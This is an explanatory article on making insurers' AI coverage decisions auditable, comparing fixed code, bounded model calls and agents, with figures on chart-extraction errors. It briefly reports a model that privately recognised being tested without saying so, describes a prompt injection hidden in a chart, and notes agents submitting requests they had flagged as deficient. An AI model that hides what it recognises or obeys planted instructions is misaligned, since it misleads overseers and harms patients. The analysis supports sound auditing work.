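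Another approach is to translate a model's internal activity into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two models to do this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One describes the activity in plain text, and the other tries to reconstruct it from the description alone. Closer reconstructions earn a higher reward in training. When Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before release, it revealed cases in which the model internally represented that it was being tested but its output did not mention this.

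The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward faithful explanations, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods. Such a translation might help an investigator decide where to look, but it would be a weak basis for telling a patient why an insurer refused her treatment. Lindsey argues that as written reasoning becomes less informative, improving, testing and deploying methods that inspect a model's internal activity directly becomes more urgent.

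### The case for auditing records and results

Some people would say that requiring a readable rule is too strict a standard for software, since nobody can read a rule in a human reviewer's brain either. Hospitals, insurers and courts judge reviewers by their notes, the evidence they cite and how often they turn out to be wrong. They would argue that an insurer could judge a model the same way, by its stored outputs, citations and error rate.

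Citations are the most persuasive part of this argument because they often let a person check an answer without knowing how it was produced. Suppose a model denies the GLP-1 request and cites the step-therapy sentence in the policy and the sentence about vomiting in the chart. A clinician can compare the two sentences and decide whether the denial is right.

Mastari's *Auditable medical AI in surgery* sets out a stricter version of this idea. The system must support each medical claim with an identifiable passage from a version-controlled library. Otherwise, it must withhold the claim or refer the question to a clinician. Mastari cites an evaluation on breast-cancer decisions in which an LLM with document search made no fewer unjustified inferences than one without it, but adding a step that graded the evidence before allowing a claim did reduce unsupported claims.

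Zhang and Kong (2025), in *Haibu Mathematical-Medical Intelligent Agent*, applied a similar approach to administrative work, including decisions under complex medical insurance policies. Their system works in four stages:

1. One LLM breaks the task into small steps.
2. Another carries out each step and cites evidence for it.
3. The system logs every prompt, document and output.
4. A separate LLM audits the log for gaps in logic and unsupported claims.

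On synthetic cases with planted errors, the system caught more than 98% of the errors on average and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the correct cases. Zhang and Kong acknowledge that the auditing model can be wrong, so they suggest running the audit several times with different prompts or models and sending disagreements to a person. They treat the audits as independent experiments, which is optimistic because similar models may well miss the same errors. Their system also relies heavily on written rules. An LLM extracts if-then statements from manuals, and experts must approve each one before the system uses it.

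Another good argument against relying on fixed code is that it can mishandle unusual patients. Suppose a woman with back pain cannot start physical therapy because she has just had heart surgery. The MRI program counts zero weeks of treatment and reports that she does not meet the criteria. Anyone can see exactly why the program reached that result, but she still has no scan. A clinician or an LLM that read her whole chart might realise that the requirement makes no sense for her. A programmer can add an exception for such patients only after somebody has thought of them.

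Insurers can reduce this problem by having the code approve the clear cases and send all others to a clinician, as the MRI program does. That helps only if the clinician has the freedom and time to look beyond the rule. Fixed code is easier to audit partly because it uses only the factors written into it, and for some patients the factors that matter were left out.

Citations can show that the chart and the policy support one denial, but not whether the model would treat the next patient with the same facts the same way, or did so last week. An insurer using a model needs statistics to find that out.

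### What a sample of decisions can show

An auditor might pick *n* decisions at random, have experts review them, and find no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, because the sample may have missed the errors by luck. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of finding none in *n* decisions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

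(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Decisions checked, with no errors found | Upper limit on the error rate | Errors this would allow in a million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The limit applies only if the sample is random, the software stays the same and the experts recognise any errors. The error rate for a small group could also be much higher than the limit. If a sample of 3,000 includes 30 patients with a rare disease, finding no errors among those 30 gives an upper limit of about 10% for patients with that disease.

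Insurers that use fixed code also need such samples. Testing all 1,024 combinations shows what the code does with the facts it receives, but not how often those facts are wrong, which insurers can estimate by checking a random sample of real decisions against patients' charts.

However, statistics do not explain an individual denial. Even if an insurer proves that 99.9% of its decisions are correct, the woman who wanted the GLP-1 drug still does not know whether hers was wrong or which criterion she failed. To appeal, she needs to know that criterion and the fact the insurer used to decide she failed it.

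### An anaemia protocol in a prompt

A small study from the Mayo Clinic gives some idea of how much written rules can improve a model. In *A Deterministic LLM Framework for Safe, Protocol-Adherent Clinical Decision Support*, Arriola-Montenegro, Thongprayoon and colleagues tested an LLM on treating anaemia in people on dialysis. Doctors treat this condition with iron and drugs that stimulate red blood cell production, following strict rules on dose and timing. The system, AnemiaCare HD, takes six inputs: the patient's haemoglobin level, its rate of change, the direction of the trend, two measures of iron, and the current drug dose.

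The researchers invented 600 cases based on their institution's protocol. For the first 300, they gave the model only a loosely structured prompt, and two kidney specialists judged that 96 of its recommendations (32%) followed the protocol. The model made mistakes in adjusting drug doses, giving iron and timing. For the other 300, the prompt spelled out the dosing rules, timing safeguards and safety alerts, and all 300 recommendations followed the protocol.

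By the rule of three, 300 cases without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to about 1%, and this bound applies only to similar simulated cases. Arriola-Montenegro and colleagues say that the system still needs prospective validation, meaning a test on new patients as their care happens. They also call the system deterministic, but 300 correct cases do not establish that, because testing repeatability would require running the same case many times.

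The model in this study followed explicit rules with no observed errors, a result that supporters of model-made decisions can fairly cite. But a programmer could write the same rules as if-then code, since they are explicit enough for a prompt and the inputs are six measured values. This weakens the case for having a model make the decision. A tester could check the code on both sides of every threshold, and the program would do the same thing each time on any server. The model could still be useful for finding the six values in a chart or explaining the recommendation to a patient.

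### When code becomes hard to read

Fixed code can also become unreadable. Twenty yes-or-no conditions can combine into 1,048,576 cases, and thirty into more than a billion. A computer can easily run a million cases, but no group of clinicians can state the right answer to each one. Reviewers then have to check branches of the code instead of individual cases, which works well only while the branches are few and mostly independent.

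Exceptions cause much of the difficulty in auditing fixed code. A plan might waive the six-week requirement for patients with a history of cancer, restore it for those who had a scan in the last 90 days, and waive it again if a symptom is new. Each line would be easy to understand, but a patient's result might depend on the order of the lines. Lookup tables can also hide rules. If the program only checks whether a treatment is on a list, the real policy is in the list, which may have thousands of rows. Field names can also mislead. A reader would probably misunderstand a field called "therapy failed" if the code sets it to true only for patients who completed 90 days of treatment.

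Code is easy to audit only when its conditions mean something to a person who knows the policy and are few enough to check. Even a neural network is technically a fixed program that does a lot of arithmetic, and some predictive models consist entirely of if-then statements. One common type adds up the scores of hundreds of decision trees, each a set of yes-or-no tests on the patient's data. Software can print every branch, but an auditor who read them all might not find one that matches a coverage criterion.

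Trooskens and colleagues keep each piece of AI-written logic to between 20 and 50 lines, inside templates that developers have already tested. This makes each piece readable, but a complicated policy may need many of them. An LLM can also write a thousand lines nearly as easily as fifty, so an insurer that wants code that people can review has to limit its length itself.

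## How can AI write the decision code and then stay out of the decision?

An insurer can have an LLM turn a coverage rule into code, test the code, and then run it on every request without the LLM. People already do something similar with databases. An LLM can translate a question into a query once, and the database can then run that query any number of times. Trooskens and colleagues cite this as a forerunner of compiled AI, which is named after the compiler, a tool that translates a programmer's text into a runnable program before anyone uses it.

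They define a compiled AI system by three properties:

- The model runs once, when it generates the code, and does not run again for each case.
- The released workflow is static code that makes no further model calls.
- Every program passes checks of security, syntax, execution and accuracy before release.

Taken literally, the second property would exclude their own GLP-1 workflow, in which an LLM reads every chart. They allow this kind of step as a bounded model call, and in places they claim repeatability only for the "control plane", the code that determines the next step. "Compiled" can therefore describe a program that never calls a model or one that calls a model for every patient. An insurer buying such a system should ask which kind it is getting.

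### From specification to released program

The process starts with a specification in YAML, a plain-text format. The specification lists the inputs, the steps and the rule. For the MRI scan, it would name the date treatment began, the date of the request and the warning symptom, and it would state the six-week requirement. The remaining steps are automatic:

1. A program called the orchestrator picks a template, which is tested code for a common kind of job, such as working through a batch of requests and saving progress along the way.
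2. It adds tested modules for routine work, such as reading a database or sending a notification.
3. It combines the specification with standing instructions, for example on HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, and sends everything to the LLM.
4. The LLM writes the one missing piece, the business logic. For the MRI scan, that means two tests and their results.
5. The orchestrator puts this piece into the template and runs four checks on the whole program.

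The templates and modules already contain the database and network code, so the LLM has little opportunity to use a function or database field that does not exist. It can still get the rule wrong, and only some of the checks could reveal that.

| Check | What the software does | A fault it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Scans the code for known weaknesses | A form that lets a user slip commands into a database query |
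| Syntax | Parses the code and checks the types of values | A comparison between a date and a word |
| Execution | Runs the program in isolation on test inputs | A crash when the chart has no treatment date |
| Accuracy | Compares the results with known correct answers | A threshold of five weeks where the policy has six |

The first three checks require no knowledge of the coverage policy. Only the accuracy check compares the program's results with what the policy requires, and people must work out the right answers beforehand. If the LLM wrote "more than six weeks" where the policy has "at least six", the program would pass unless a test patient had received exactly six weeks of treatment.

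When a program fails a check, the system sends the error message back to the LLM and asks for a new version. In their public repository, Trooskens and colleagues allow up to five attempts. However, the algorithm printed in the paper generates new code after a failure and moves on to the next check without repeating the one that failed. Accuracy is the last check, so if a program failed it, the new version would go into use unchecked. The repository's diagram sends new code back through the pipeline, and the paper states that every program passes all four checks, so the printed algorithm is probably a simplification. An insurer would still want to see whether the software follows the diagram or the printed algorithm.

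The researchers also propose regenerating parts of the code when monitoring shows that accuracy has fallen. The LLM may write the code differently each time, even if the specification has not changed. The insurer therefore has to archive the code as well as the specification, and repeat the checks on each new version.

The security check has the clearest measurements. It caught 15 of 20 deliberately vulnerable programs (75%) and raised no false alarms on 20 harmless ones. The paper's headline figure of 87.5% combines the two groups. The repository gives 100% for its set of 20 test programs and does not explain the difference. If the 75% is right, the check missed a quarter of the vulnerable programs, which is a good reason for an insurer to add its own security review.

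### What is a repeated case?

The researchers first tested the method on 400 items from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of how well models operate other software. That number matches the size of the benchmark's "simple" category, where each item describes one function and requires exactly one call to it, according to the dataset's description, *BFCL*. An item might ask for the area of a triangle with a base of 10 and a height of 5, and the correct answer would call an area function with those two numbers. All the tests used Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025.

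Compiled AI completed 384 of the 400 items (96%). Generating a program took 9,600 tokens, and running it took none. Asking the model directly took 552 tokens each time. The break-even point is the number of cases at which the two totals are equal:

n = 9,600 / 552 ≈ 17.4

From the 18th case onwards, the program uses fewer tokens in total than the direct method. At 1,000 cases, the direct method uses about 57 times as many. The program was also faster, with a median time of 4.5 milliseconds compared with about two seconds for the direct method.

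These figures apply only if one program serves many cases, which the benchmark does not seem to test, so the savings at 1,000 cases are a projection. Trooskens and colleagues describe the failures as 16 of 400 compilations, which implies that they generated a separate program for each item. At 9,600 tokens each, 400 programs would take 3.84 million tokens, while asking the model directly 400 times would take 220,800, so compiling would have used about 17 times as many tokens on the benchmark.

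It is also unclear what the 18th case would be. If it is the same question about the same triangle, storing the first answer would work as well as writing a program. If it describes a different triangle in different words, the program has to find the two numbers without a model, and the published results do not show how often it would succeed.

In coverage work, a repeated case is another patient under the same rule, whose facts the program receives in the same fields. A large plan would soon receive its 18th MRI request, but the break-even point would hardly matter to it, because generating a program costs at most 72 cents at the price the researchers used, $75 per million output tokens. The insurer would spend far more on work the calculation leaves out, which includes writing the specification, having clinicians settle the right answers for the test cases, and having people review the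 code.

Trooskens and colleagues also report that programs that passed the checks ran with 100% reliability. This result is weaker than it sounds, because the accuracy check had already removed every program whose output differed from the expected answer. But it does show the value of that check. Without it, by their account, the 16 wrong programs would have gone into use and run smoothly, giving operators no sign that the answers were wrong.

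The AI-written programs had more branches on average than code written by people, which counts against the method as an aid to auditing. Their cyclomatic complexity, a standard measure of how many independent paths run through a program, averaged 23.8, compared with 8 for code written by people and the project's own target of below 10. For simple code, the measure equals the number of tests plus one, so the eleven-line MRI program, with two tests for coverage and one for urgency, scores 4. The researchers attribute the higher scores to the long lists of separate cases that LLMs tend to write. Such a list can still be quite readable, but a reviewer has more branches to check.

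### Reading 5,680 invoices

The second benchmark is closer to the paperwork insurers receive. It has 5,680 invoices from hundreds of vendors, in many layouts and often with poor text recognition. The task was to find key fields, such as the invoice number and the total, and read the line items.

| Method | Key fields correct | Line items correct | Time per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern matching, with no model | 20.3% | 59.7% | 0.6 milliseconds |
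| Fixed code with bounded model calls | 80.0% | 80.4% | 2.7 seconds |
| Direct LLM | 80.0% | 74.5% | 6.3 seconds |

Pattern matching looks for fixed arrangements of text, such as a number after the word "Total". It gives the same answer for the same text every time, but here it found only 10.1% of customer names and 9.2% of currency amounts, because vendors write these in too many ways for a short list of patterns to cover. This is good evidence that some steps need a model, although a programmer who spent more time might have written better patterns.

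With bounded calls, the code rejects an answer in the wrong format and asks the model again. This method was only as accurate as the direct LLM on key fields, getting one in five wrong, but it did better on line items. Newer models would probably do better with either method. The table gives the median time. The average was 10.3 seconds, longer than for the direct LLM, because about one invoice in ten needed retries and the slowest took three minutes.

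*DocILE Benchmark for Document Information Localization and Extraction* (2023), which introduced the invoices, calls the task "Key Information Localization and Extraction" (KILE), so it includes finding where a value appears on the page. Trooskens and colleagues expand the same abbreviation differently and describe their score as an exact match on the field. That score does not measure location, which an auditor tracing a decision would also want.

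Bounded calls also bring back a security risk. Someone can hide an instruction in a document, such as a sentence telling the model to record that an earlier treatment failed, and a model that reads every chart might follow it. Full compilation removes this risk because the compiled program never calls a model.

Neither benchmark is a healthcare workflow. Five of the paper's nine authors work for XY.AI Labs, which sells AI automation to healthcare providers for billing, data entry, document processing and scheduling, according to KVIA's *More and better patient care*. The paper's code, specifications and expected outputs are public, so other researchers can repeat the tests.

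### When people write the steps

In *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), people do more of the work. Experts at the technology company Alibaba write a procedure as code, often with an LLM helping to draft it. The code, called a blueprint, fixes the order of the steps. An LLM handles narrow tasks during the procedure but never chooses which step comes next.

The test of the blueprint system used 1,000 requests for travel plans. Each plan had to meet the traveller's requirements, such as a budget, and common-sense rules, such as returning to the starting city and not visiting the same restaurant twice. The system produced a fully valid plan for 35.56% of the requests. The best rival system, Google's ATLAS, did so for 18.00% with the same underlying model.

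Qiu and colleagues tested whether the blueprint system did better simply because it had more rules. For 100 of the tasks, they put all of the blueprint's rules into the rival systems' prompts. The blueprint system still scored 37.2, and the best rival scored 24.5. The size of the gap is hard to interpret because the researchers define the score as an average of two rates, and the rates from their main test would give the blueprint system about 71, not 37. The ranking is probably more reliable than the scores themselves.

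The restaurant rule shows why the ranking is plausible. In the main test, a standard agent repeated a restaurant 156 times and ATLAS 20 times. The blueprint system never did, because its code removes each restaurant from the list once the traveller has eaten there. An insurer faces the same choice with the MRI rule. It can put the requirement for six weeks of treatment in a prompt, which the model will usually follow, or in code as `weeks >= 6`.

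But code enforces only the rules someone has written into it. The blueprint system violated the travellers' explicit requirements 336 times, compared with 265 times for ATLAS. Qiu and colleagues had concentrated on the common-sense rules and expect that further checks would close this gap.

The advantage also depended on the model, at more than 18 percentage points with GPT-5.2 but only 5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models that follow written instructions more reliably may well reduce the advantage further, as the anaemia protocol's 300 correct cases suggest. If so, the main reason to prefer fixed code will be that people can read its rules, not that it is more accurate.

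Alibaba also uses blueprints to diagnose faults in its own software. One workflow takes a snapshot of a server's memory, which briefly freezes the server. The code blocks the snapshot while customers are still using that server. Staff counted about six freezes affecting customers per quarter before this safeguard and none afterwards. In a second workflow, which investigates crashes in a phone app, false reports fell from about 30% to 8%. The code now passes unclear crashes to a person and issues no report without a candidate cause. When the researchers removed safeguards, the workflows produced invented explanations. These figures come from the company's own operations, not a controlled experiment.

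A coverage program could use similar safeguards. It could send a case to the denial queue only if the record includes the criterion that failed and the page that supports the finding. This would not make the model better at reading charts, but it would stop the program from issuing untraceable denials.

Qiu and colleagues also report that over 90% of 53 workflows reached a passing version within five rounds of dialogue between a person and an AI assistant. "Passing" meant that the program met its own conditions on a simple trial task and a reviewer approved it, which is a fairly low bar for medical decisions. Some of the others failed because the business rules contradicted themselves, and the people who owned the rules had to resolve the conflict first. Coverage policies probably contain such conflicts too. A person or a model deciding case by case can miss them, but a programmer has to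 choose one reading.

### Rules in a table

A policy does not have to become program text. Decision Model and Notation (DMN), a standard published by the industry consortium Object Management Group (OMG), is used to describe decisions in a form that business staff can read and software can run. One of its main tools is the decision table, which OMG's *Decision Model and Notation* (2024) defines as a set of rules that map groups of input values to results. The GLP-1 rule needs four rows. A dash means the input makes no difference.

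| Type 2 diabetes | BMI | Step therapy failed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | – | – | Approve |
| No | 30 or more | Yes | Approve |
| No | 30 or more | No | Deny |
| No | Under 30 | – | Deny |

Exactly one row applies to each patient, as DMN's default setting, "unique", requires. Another setting, "first", allows rows to overlap and uses the first one that matches, much as if-then code does. In a task description for adding these settings to its own rules software, Red Hat repeats the standard's warning that "first" tables are not good practice because their meaning depends on the order of the rows. Exceptions to exceptions cause the same problem in code, so a unique table is a useful constraint for a policy that has many of them.

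DMN also lets the author declare which values an input may take. The GLP-1 table could limit BMI to values between 10 and 100. The person checking the rule would then see the range beside the BMI column instead of having to search for it elsewhere in the program.

An LLM could draft such a table from the policy, a clinician could correct it, and software could run the corrected table directly. The clinician would then have approved the logic itself, without relying on a programmer to translate it. But an insurer that uses DMN may not have executable rules, since DMN's lowest conformance level accepts logic in plain English. DMN also treats the link from a rule to its policy passage as documentation outside the logic, so somebody has to keep it up to date. A long policy needs many connected tables, which can become as hard to follow as long code.

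### Fixed code, a bounded call or an agent?

An agent is an LLM that chooses its own next step, using tools such as a search engine or a database, and determines when the task is finished. Trooskens and colleagues recommend agents only for open-ended tasks, where the steps have to be discovered along the way. The invented examples below apply their advice to coverage work.

| Arrangement | Where it fits | Example |
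|---|---|---|
| Fixed code alone | The facts are already in fields and the rule is explicit | Counting the weeks between two dates |
| Fixed code with bounded calls | The order of steps is known, but a step involves reading | Looking for a warning symptom in a doctor's note |
| Free-running agent | Nobody can list the steps in advance | Finding out why a hospital's records never arrived |

They expect most real workflows to be of the mixed kind. An insurer has to choose for each step, because one request may involve all three. Engineers at Microsoft (2026) reached a similar view after evaluating their own pipeline. They concluded that software should guarantee the facts that can be determined exactly, and that the model should make only narrow, explicit judgements. They had first blamed the prompt, but found that the mistake was giving the LLM work that belonged in ordinary code.

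An insurer can also make fewer model calls by changing the form. If the doctor enters the date physical therapy began, the program does not need a model to find it in a note. This gives the doctor a little more work, and the insurer should still be able to check the entry against the chart.

*Building an internal agent* describes a company tool in which a single setting determines whether an LLM or a script coordinates each workflow. The LLM is the default. For coverage decisions, defaulting to a script would be safer, so that nobody hands control to a model just by leaving out the setting.

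A hybrid design, in which an agent calls fixed rules as tools, is attractive because it combines flexible conversation with exact calculations. *Can You Trust an LLM with Clinical Decisions?* describes one for prescribing antibiotics for sinusitis. Svirbely, who wrote it, is a physician writing for Trisotech, which sells DMN software. The LLM talks to the user and calls three DMN services, which estimate kidney function, choose the drug and dose, and check for interactions with other drugs. The LLM is instructed in its prompt to use these services and not to draw its own clinical conclusions.

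Svirbely admits that such an instruction is not enough to control the model. The LLM decides which service to call and when, so it could skip the interaction check even if every table worked perfectly. Svirbely would prefer a process that calls the services in a fixed order, and used an LLM only because the exercise required it. The exercise also supplied a formula for kidney function that lacked the usual adjustment for women. The service followed the formula as given, so it would repeat the error for every female patient.

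For coverage decisions, an agent is best used only before the decision, for work such as collecting missing records. Qiu and colleagues' results support this division. On a benchmark of simulated science experiments, some tasks required discoveries that no fixed procedure could anticipate, and there the blueprint mainly improved efficiency and consistency. Coverage rules suit fixed code much better than those tasks do, because the insurer has to write down its criteria anyway.

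### Auditing the GLP-1 listing

Trooskens and colleagues print the specification and code of their GLP-1 workflow in an appendix. The workflow is illustrative, so its faults are not evidence about any insurer's software. It is still a good exercise for an auditor, who can compare the two documents line by line because both fit on about a page.

| Specification | Printed code |
|---|---|
| Approve for type 2 diabetes, or for a BMI of at least 30 with failed step therapy; otherwise deny | The same rule |
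| BMI must be above 10 and below 100 | No BMI check; A1C must be above 3 and below 20 |
| The blood-sugar field is `current_a1c` | The code reads a field called `a1c` |
| Compliance list includes CMS decision timeframes | No deadline |

Some of the missing parts could be in code the researchers do not show. The difference in field names is the easiest to detect because the program would probably stop with an error on its first run, unless another part of the system translates one name into the other.

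The BMI check is more serious. Suppose a man without diabetes has a BMI of 31, and an earlier treatment has failed. Under the policy, the plan should approve the drug. The model reads his chart and loses track of the decimal point, so that 31 becomes 3.1. If no unprinted code checks his BMI, the program runs like this:

1. The model returns four values: no diabetes, an A1C of 5.5, a BMI of 3.1, and failed step therapy.
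2. The code tests the A1C. A value of 5.5 is within the range, so it does not ask for human review.
3. It sets the result to "denied" and the reason to "Does not meet criteria", as it does at this point for every patient.
4. It tests for diabetes and finds none.
5. It tests whether BMI is at least 30. Since 3.1 is not, the denial stands.
6. It logs the denial and the label "v1.0".
7. It returns the denial with its reason.

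The program can attempt the extraction three times, but it retries only after an error, and 3.1 doesn't cause one because it is a valid number. No clinician sees the case before the denial goes out. A clinician would probably notice the mistake at once, because no living adult has a BMI of 3.1.

Two more lines before step 3 would have stopped the denial:

```
if not (10 < bmi < 100):
    send the case to a person, with the reason "Suspicious BMI"
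```

The specification does not define what should happen when the check fails. Sending the case to a person would match how the code handles a suspicious A1C.

The A1C check is an odd substitute, because a misread BMI can change the decision, but the coverage rule doesn't use A1C. The check can delay a request that the plan should approve. If the model reads a diabetic patient's A1C of 5.5 as 55, the case goes to a person, even though the diagnosis alone qualifies the patient. The check also misses a reading of zero. The code, which is in Python, tests the range only if there is an A1C value, and Python treats zero in that test as a missing value.

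The four checks might not have caught any of this. The code has no obvious security weakness, and a program without a BMI check can be good Python. It also gives the right results on ordinary test patients. It approves a diabetic, approves someone with a BMI of 33 and failed step therapy, and denies someone with a BMI of 27. The accuracy check would reveal the omission only if the test set contained a patient with an impossible BMI and the expected answer was human review. Whoever writes the tests has to include at least one case for each line of the specification, including the lines about bad data.

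Afterwards, an auditor with the four input values could follow the path in a minute. The dynamic slice contains the starting value of "denied", the diabetes test and the BMI test. It does not contain the step-therapy value, because the code never reads it once the BMI test has failed. The slice would lead the auditor directly to 3.1, but the log does not store the input values. It does not store the reason that the program returns either, though that would not have helped much, because the program returns the same words for a patient with a low BMI and a patient who has not tried another treatment.

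The program is easy to fix. It should check the BMI, give a separate reason for each failed criterion, log the four values with their sources, and send every proposed denial to a clinician with the relevant passages from the chart. These changes require someone to compare the code with the specification, but they don't require a better model.

An auditor with the inputs could trace this denial to a particular line of code, even though the code departs from its specification. The missing BMI check would have caught 3.1. But if the model had misread 31 as 13 or 29, the value would have passed the check, the plan would still have denied the drug, and someone would have had to open the chart to find the error.

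## Can the facts fed into the code be traced to the patient's chart?

Suppose a plan has fixed every fault in the GLP-1 program. A new patient's chart contains the words "possible type 2 diabetes, awaiting A1C", and the model that reads the chart enters "true" for the diagnosis, even though it is unconfirmed. The program approves the drug, the log shows which line did so, and a replay gives the same approval. An auditor would have to open the chart to find the error.

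Format and range checks can reject a BMI of 3.1, but they cannot reject this "true", because "true" is correct for many other patients.

Such mistakes can help or harm the patient. *Benchmarking large language models for clinical data extraction from Portuguese medical notes* found that models reported conditions that a note mentioned only hypothetically or listed among several possible diagnoses. They also missed conditions that a note implied, sometimes failing to recognise diabetes in a patient who regularly took metformin, a common diabetes drug. Under the GLP-1 rule, a wrongly reported condition gets a patient approved who does not qualify, while a missed condition may get a patient denied who does.

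### How often models misread records

Numbers stated in the text are the easiest facts to extract. In *Large Language Models in Radiologic Numerical Tasks*, four models looked for measurements such as the size of a lung nodule, and their accuracy ranged from 86.0% to 99.7%. The best model, GPT-5 mini, scored at least 99.0% on all three tasks. *Dementia-R1* (2026) reports that an LLM extracted 589 of 600 dementia test scores correctly (98.2%). Some of the errors were scores taken from the wrong date, which a range check would also miss.

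LLMs score lower on questions that need some interpretation. In *Using Large Language Models to Automate Data Extraction From Surgical Pathology Reports*, two human reviewers agreed on 99% of 1,008 answers about thyroid reports, while the LLM agreed with each of them on about 89%. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) covers 1,664 questions. A cancer specialist reviewed the 78 answers that an automatic grader had marked wrong and judged that 48 of them, about 3% of all answers, had clinically significant errors.

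Finding every diagnosis in a long note is harder still. *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 models on 380 notes and 29 conditions. The best overall, Llama 3.3 70B, found 76% of the conditions the human readers marked, and 70% of the conditions it reported matched their labels. All the models are now old, and the prompt did not tell them to separate current conditions from past ones. The human readers were a medical student and a first-year resident, so some of the disagreements may be human errors.

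Errors add up when a rule needs several facts. If each of four facts is right 97% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all four are right is:

0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97 = 0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89

About one request in nine would therefore contain at least one wrong fact. If each request had ten facts, about one in four would. Errors are probably not fully independent, since one bad scan can spoil several values at once, but the chance that all four facts are right is between 88% and 97% however the errors are related.

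There will be fewer wrong decisions than wrong facts, because some errors don't affect the decision. For example, a misread BMI makes no difference to a patient whose diabetes already qualifies her. An insurer should therefore measure both how often extraction errors occur and how often they change the decision.

### Linking each fact to a passage

The most direct way to trace a fact is to store the sentence it came from, with the document and page. *Unknown is not normal* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) describes a system in which an LLM must return an exact quotation with every value. Ordinary code then searches the note for the quotation and rejects the value if the quotation is missing. This check catches invented quotations and takes almost no computation.

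Checking that a quotation appears in the chart does not show that it supports the value fed into the code. A chart that says "possible type 2 diabetes" contains the exact words "type 2 diabetes" but does not confirm the diagnosis. An insurer should therefore store at least the whole sentence, and preferably the heading above it, since a heading such as "family history" changes the meaning of everything below it.

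Invented evidence seems to be rarer than evidence that doesn't support the finding. *VERGE* (Hooman, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) extracted symptoms and family history from 578 real notes at a Dallas health system. An LLM checked the evidence for 4,033 findings and flagged 367. It judged that the evidence did not support the finding in 222 of these. One finding of abdominal pain cited an accurate quotation about rectal bleeding. In at most 67 of the flagged findings, the quotation was weak, missing or absent from the note.

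The flags came from a small model and were often mistaken. The checking and correction steps fixed 98 labels but made 35 correct ones wrong, judged against a clinician's labels. The share of reported findings that were correct rose from 76% to 85%, but the system still missed three in ten of the findings present.

*χ-Bench* (Chen, Metelski and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in simulated prior authorization, insurer review and care management. Of 5,886 failed attempts by AI agents, only 0.8% were mainly due to hallucination, while 35.4% were due to errors of clinical reasoning, such as seeing the right evidence and misjudging it. A tool that looks only for invented quotations would have missed most of these failures, though developers have since released stronger models than the ones tested.

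Newer models copy text accurately but often quote too little of it to fully support their claims. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models 222 questions about medical guidelines. Claude Opus 5 attached an exact quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of them. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate of full support, at 78.3%. Most of the other quotations supported part of the claim, and a further search of the same guideline sections raised Claude Opus 5's rate to 85.1%. Results may differ for patient charts, but a reviewer who sees only the quotation could likewise be unable to confirm the whole claim.

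### Facts that the chart does not mention

Tracing a fact to the chart requires a passage to link to, and a fact marked "false" often has none. Vera Zúñiga's system therefore allows facts to be marked present, absent or unknown. When a fact is unknown, the code checks whether it could change the result and prompts the clinician only if it could.

For the MRI rule, suppose the patient's chart does not mention a warning symptom. If he has had seven weeks of treatment, the program can approve the scan without that information. If he has had five, the symptom would decide the case, so the program prompts the doctor for an answer. A program that treats an unmentioned symptom as "false" would instead report that he does not meet the criteria.

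Vera Zúñiga tested the method on 1,200 synthetic emergency cases and six medical risk scores. It put 99.4% of patients in the right risk category while asking about half as many questions as a system that asked for every missing fact. Treating missing facts as normal lowered accuracy to 91.2% and put 8.5% of patients in too low a category. An LLM wrote the notes and a program played the clinician, so the accuracy figures are optimistic. The documented facts were enough to determine the risk category in only 52% of 584 real case reports.

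Tracing facts to the chart works only if the model flags missing facts. Andrew (2026) tested this in *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* by removing the wording that showed whether a diagnosis or a treatment came first. The LLM gave an answer for 75.6% of the synthetic notes before the change and still answered for 27.7% afterwards. When a note included a sentence stating that the information was missing, the LLM never answered. Real charts rarely include such a notice, so an insurer should test its model by deleting the relevant sentence without adding one.

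### A second reading

An insurer can have a second model read the chart without seeing the first model's answer, then compare the two answers. This catches errors that only one model makes, such as reading a BMI of 31 as 13, but not errors that both make.

*Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on extracting 384 fields from research papers. One model was right and the other wrong on 14 fields, and both were wrong on 15. Comparing the two models' answers would flag the 14 fields but miss any of the 15 where both gave the same wrong answer.

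Models often give the same wrong answer. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) cites an analysis of over 350 models in which, on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that this happens more often with more accurate models and with models from the same developer. An insurer should therefore use models from different developers, which reduces shared errors but doesn't eliminate them.

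Comparing models' answers also raises false alarms. *From API to Action* compared four models on clinical trial data. Agreement on one field was below 50%, although experts rated average accuracy at 93.7% or more, because the models had often given the same answer in different words. Fields with a fixed list of answers avoid most of these false alarms.

A person can do the second reading instead. *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* found that an LLM whose output people verified was faster and more accurate than fully manual review. But people make mistakes too, and *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* reports that about 7.5% of the routine data used to judge the LLM was wrong. MACPAC warns that the way software presents a request can bias reviewers towards agreeing with it, so the second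 reader should ideally read the chart before seeing the first answer.

The second reading must also be able to stop the request. *Hard to Halt* (Nie, Chung and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on submitting prior authorization requests for genetic sequencing, using 836 synthetic patient records. When asked directly, Gemini 3 Pro found 91% of the problems in deficient records. As an agent filling in the insurer's web form, it still submitted nearly all the requests based on those records. Fixed code that blocks submission while a problem is unresolved would take that choice away from the model.

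### A confidence threshold

Many systems give each extracted value a confidence score and send values below a threshold to a person. This catches uncertain extractions, such as when a chart has two conflicting dates, but misses wrong values that score above the threshold.

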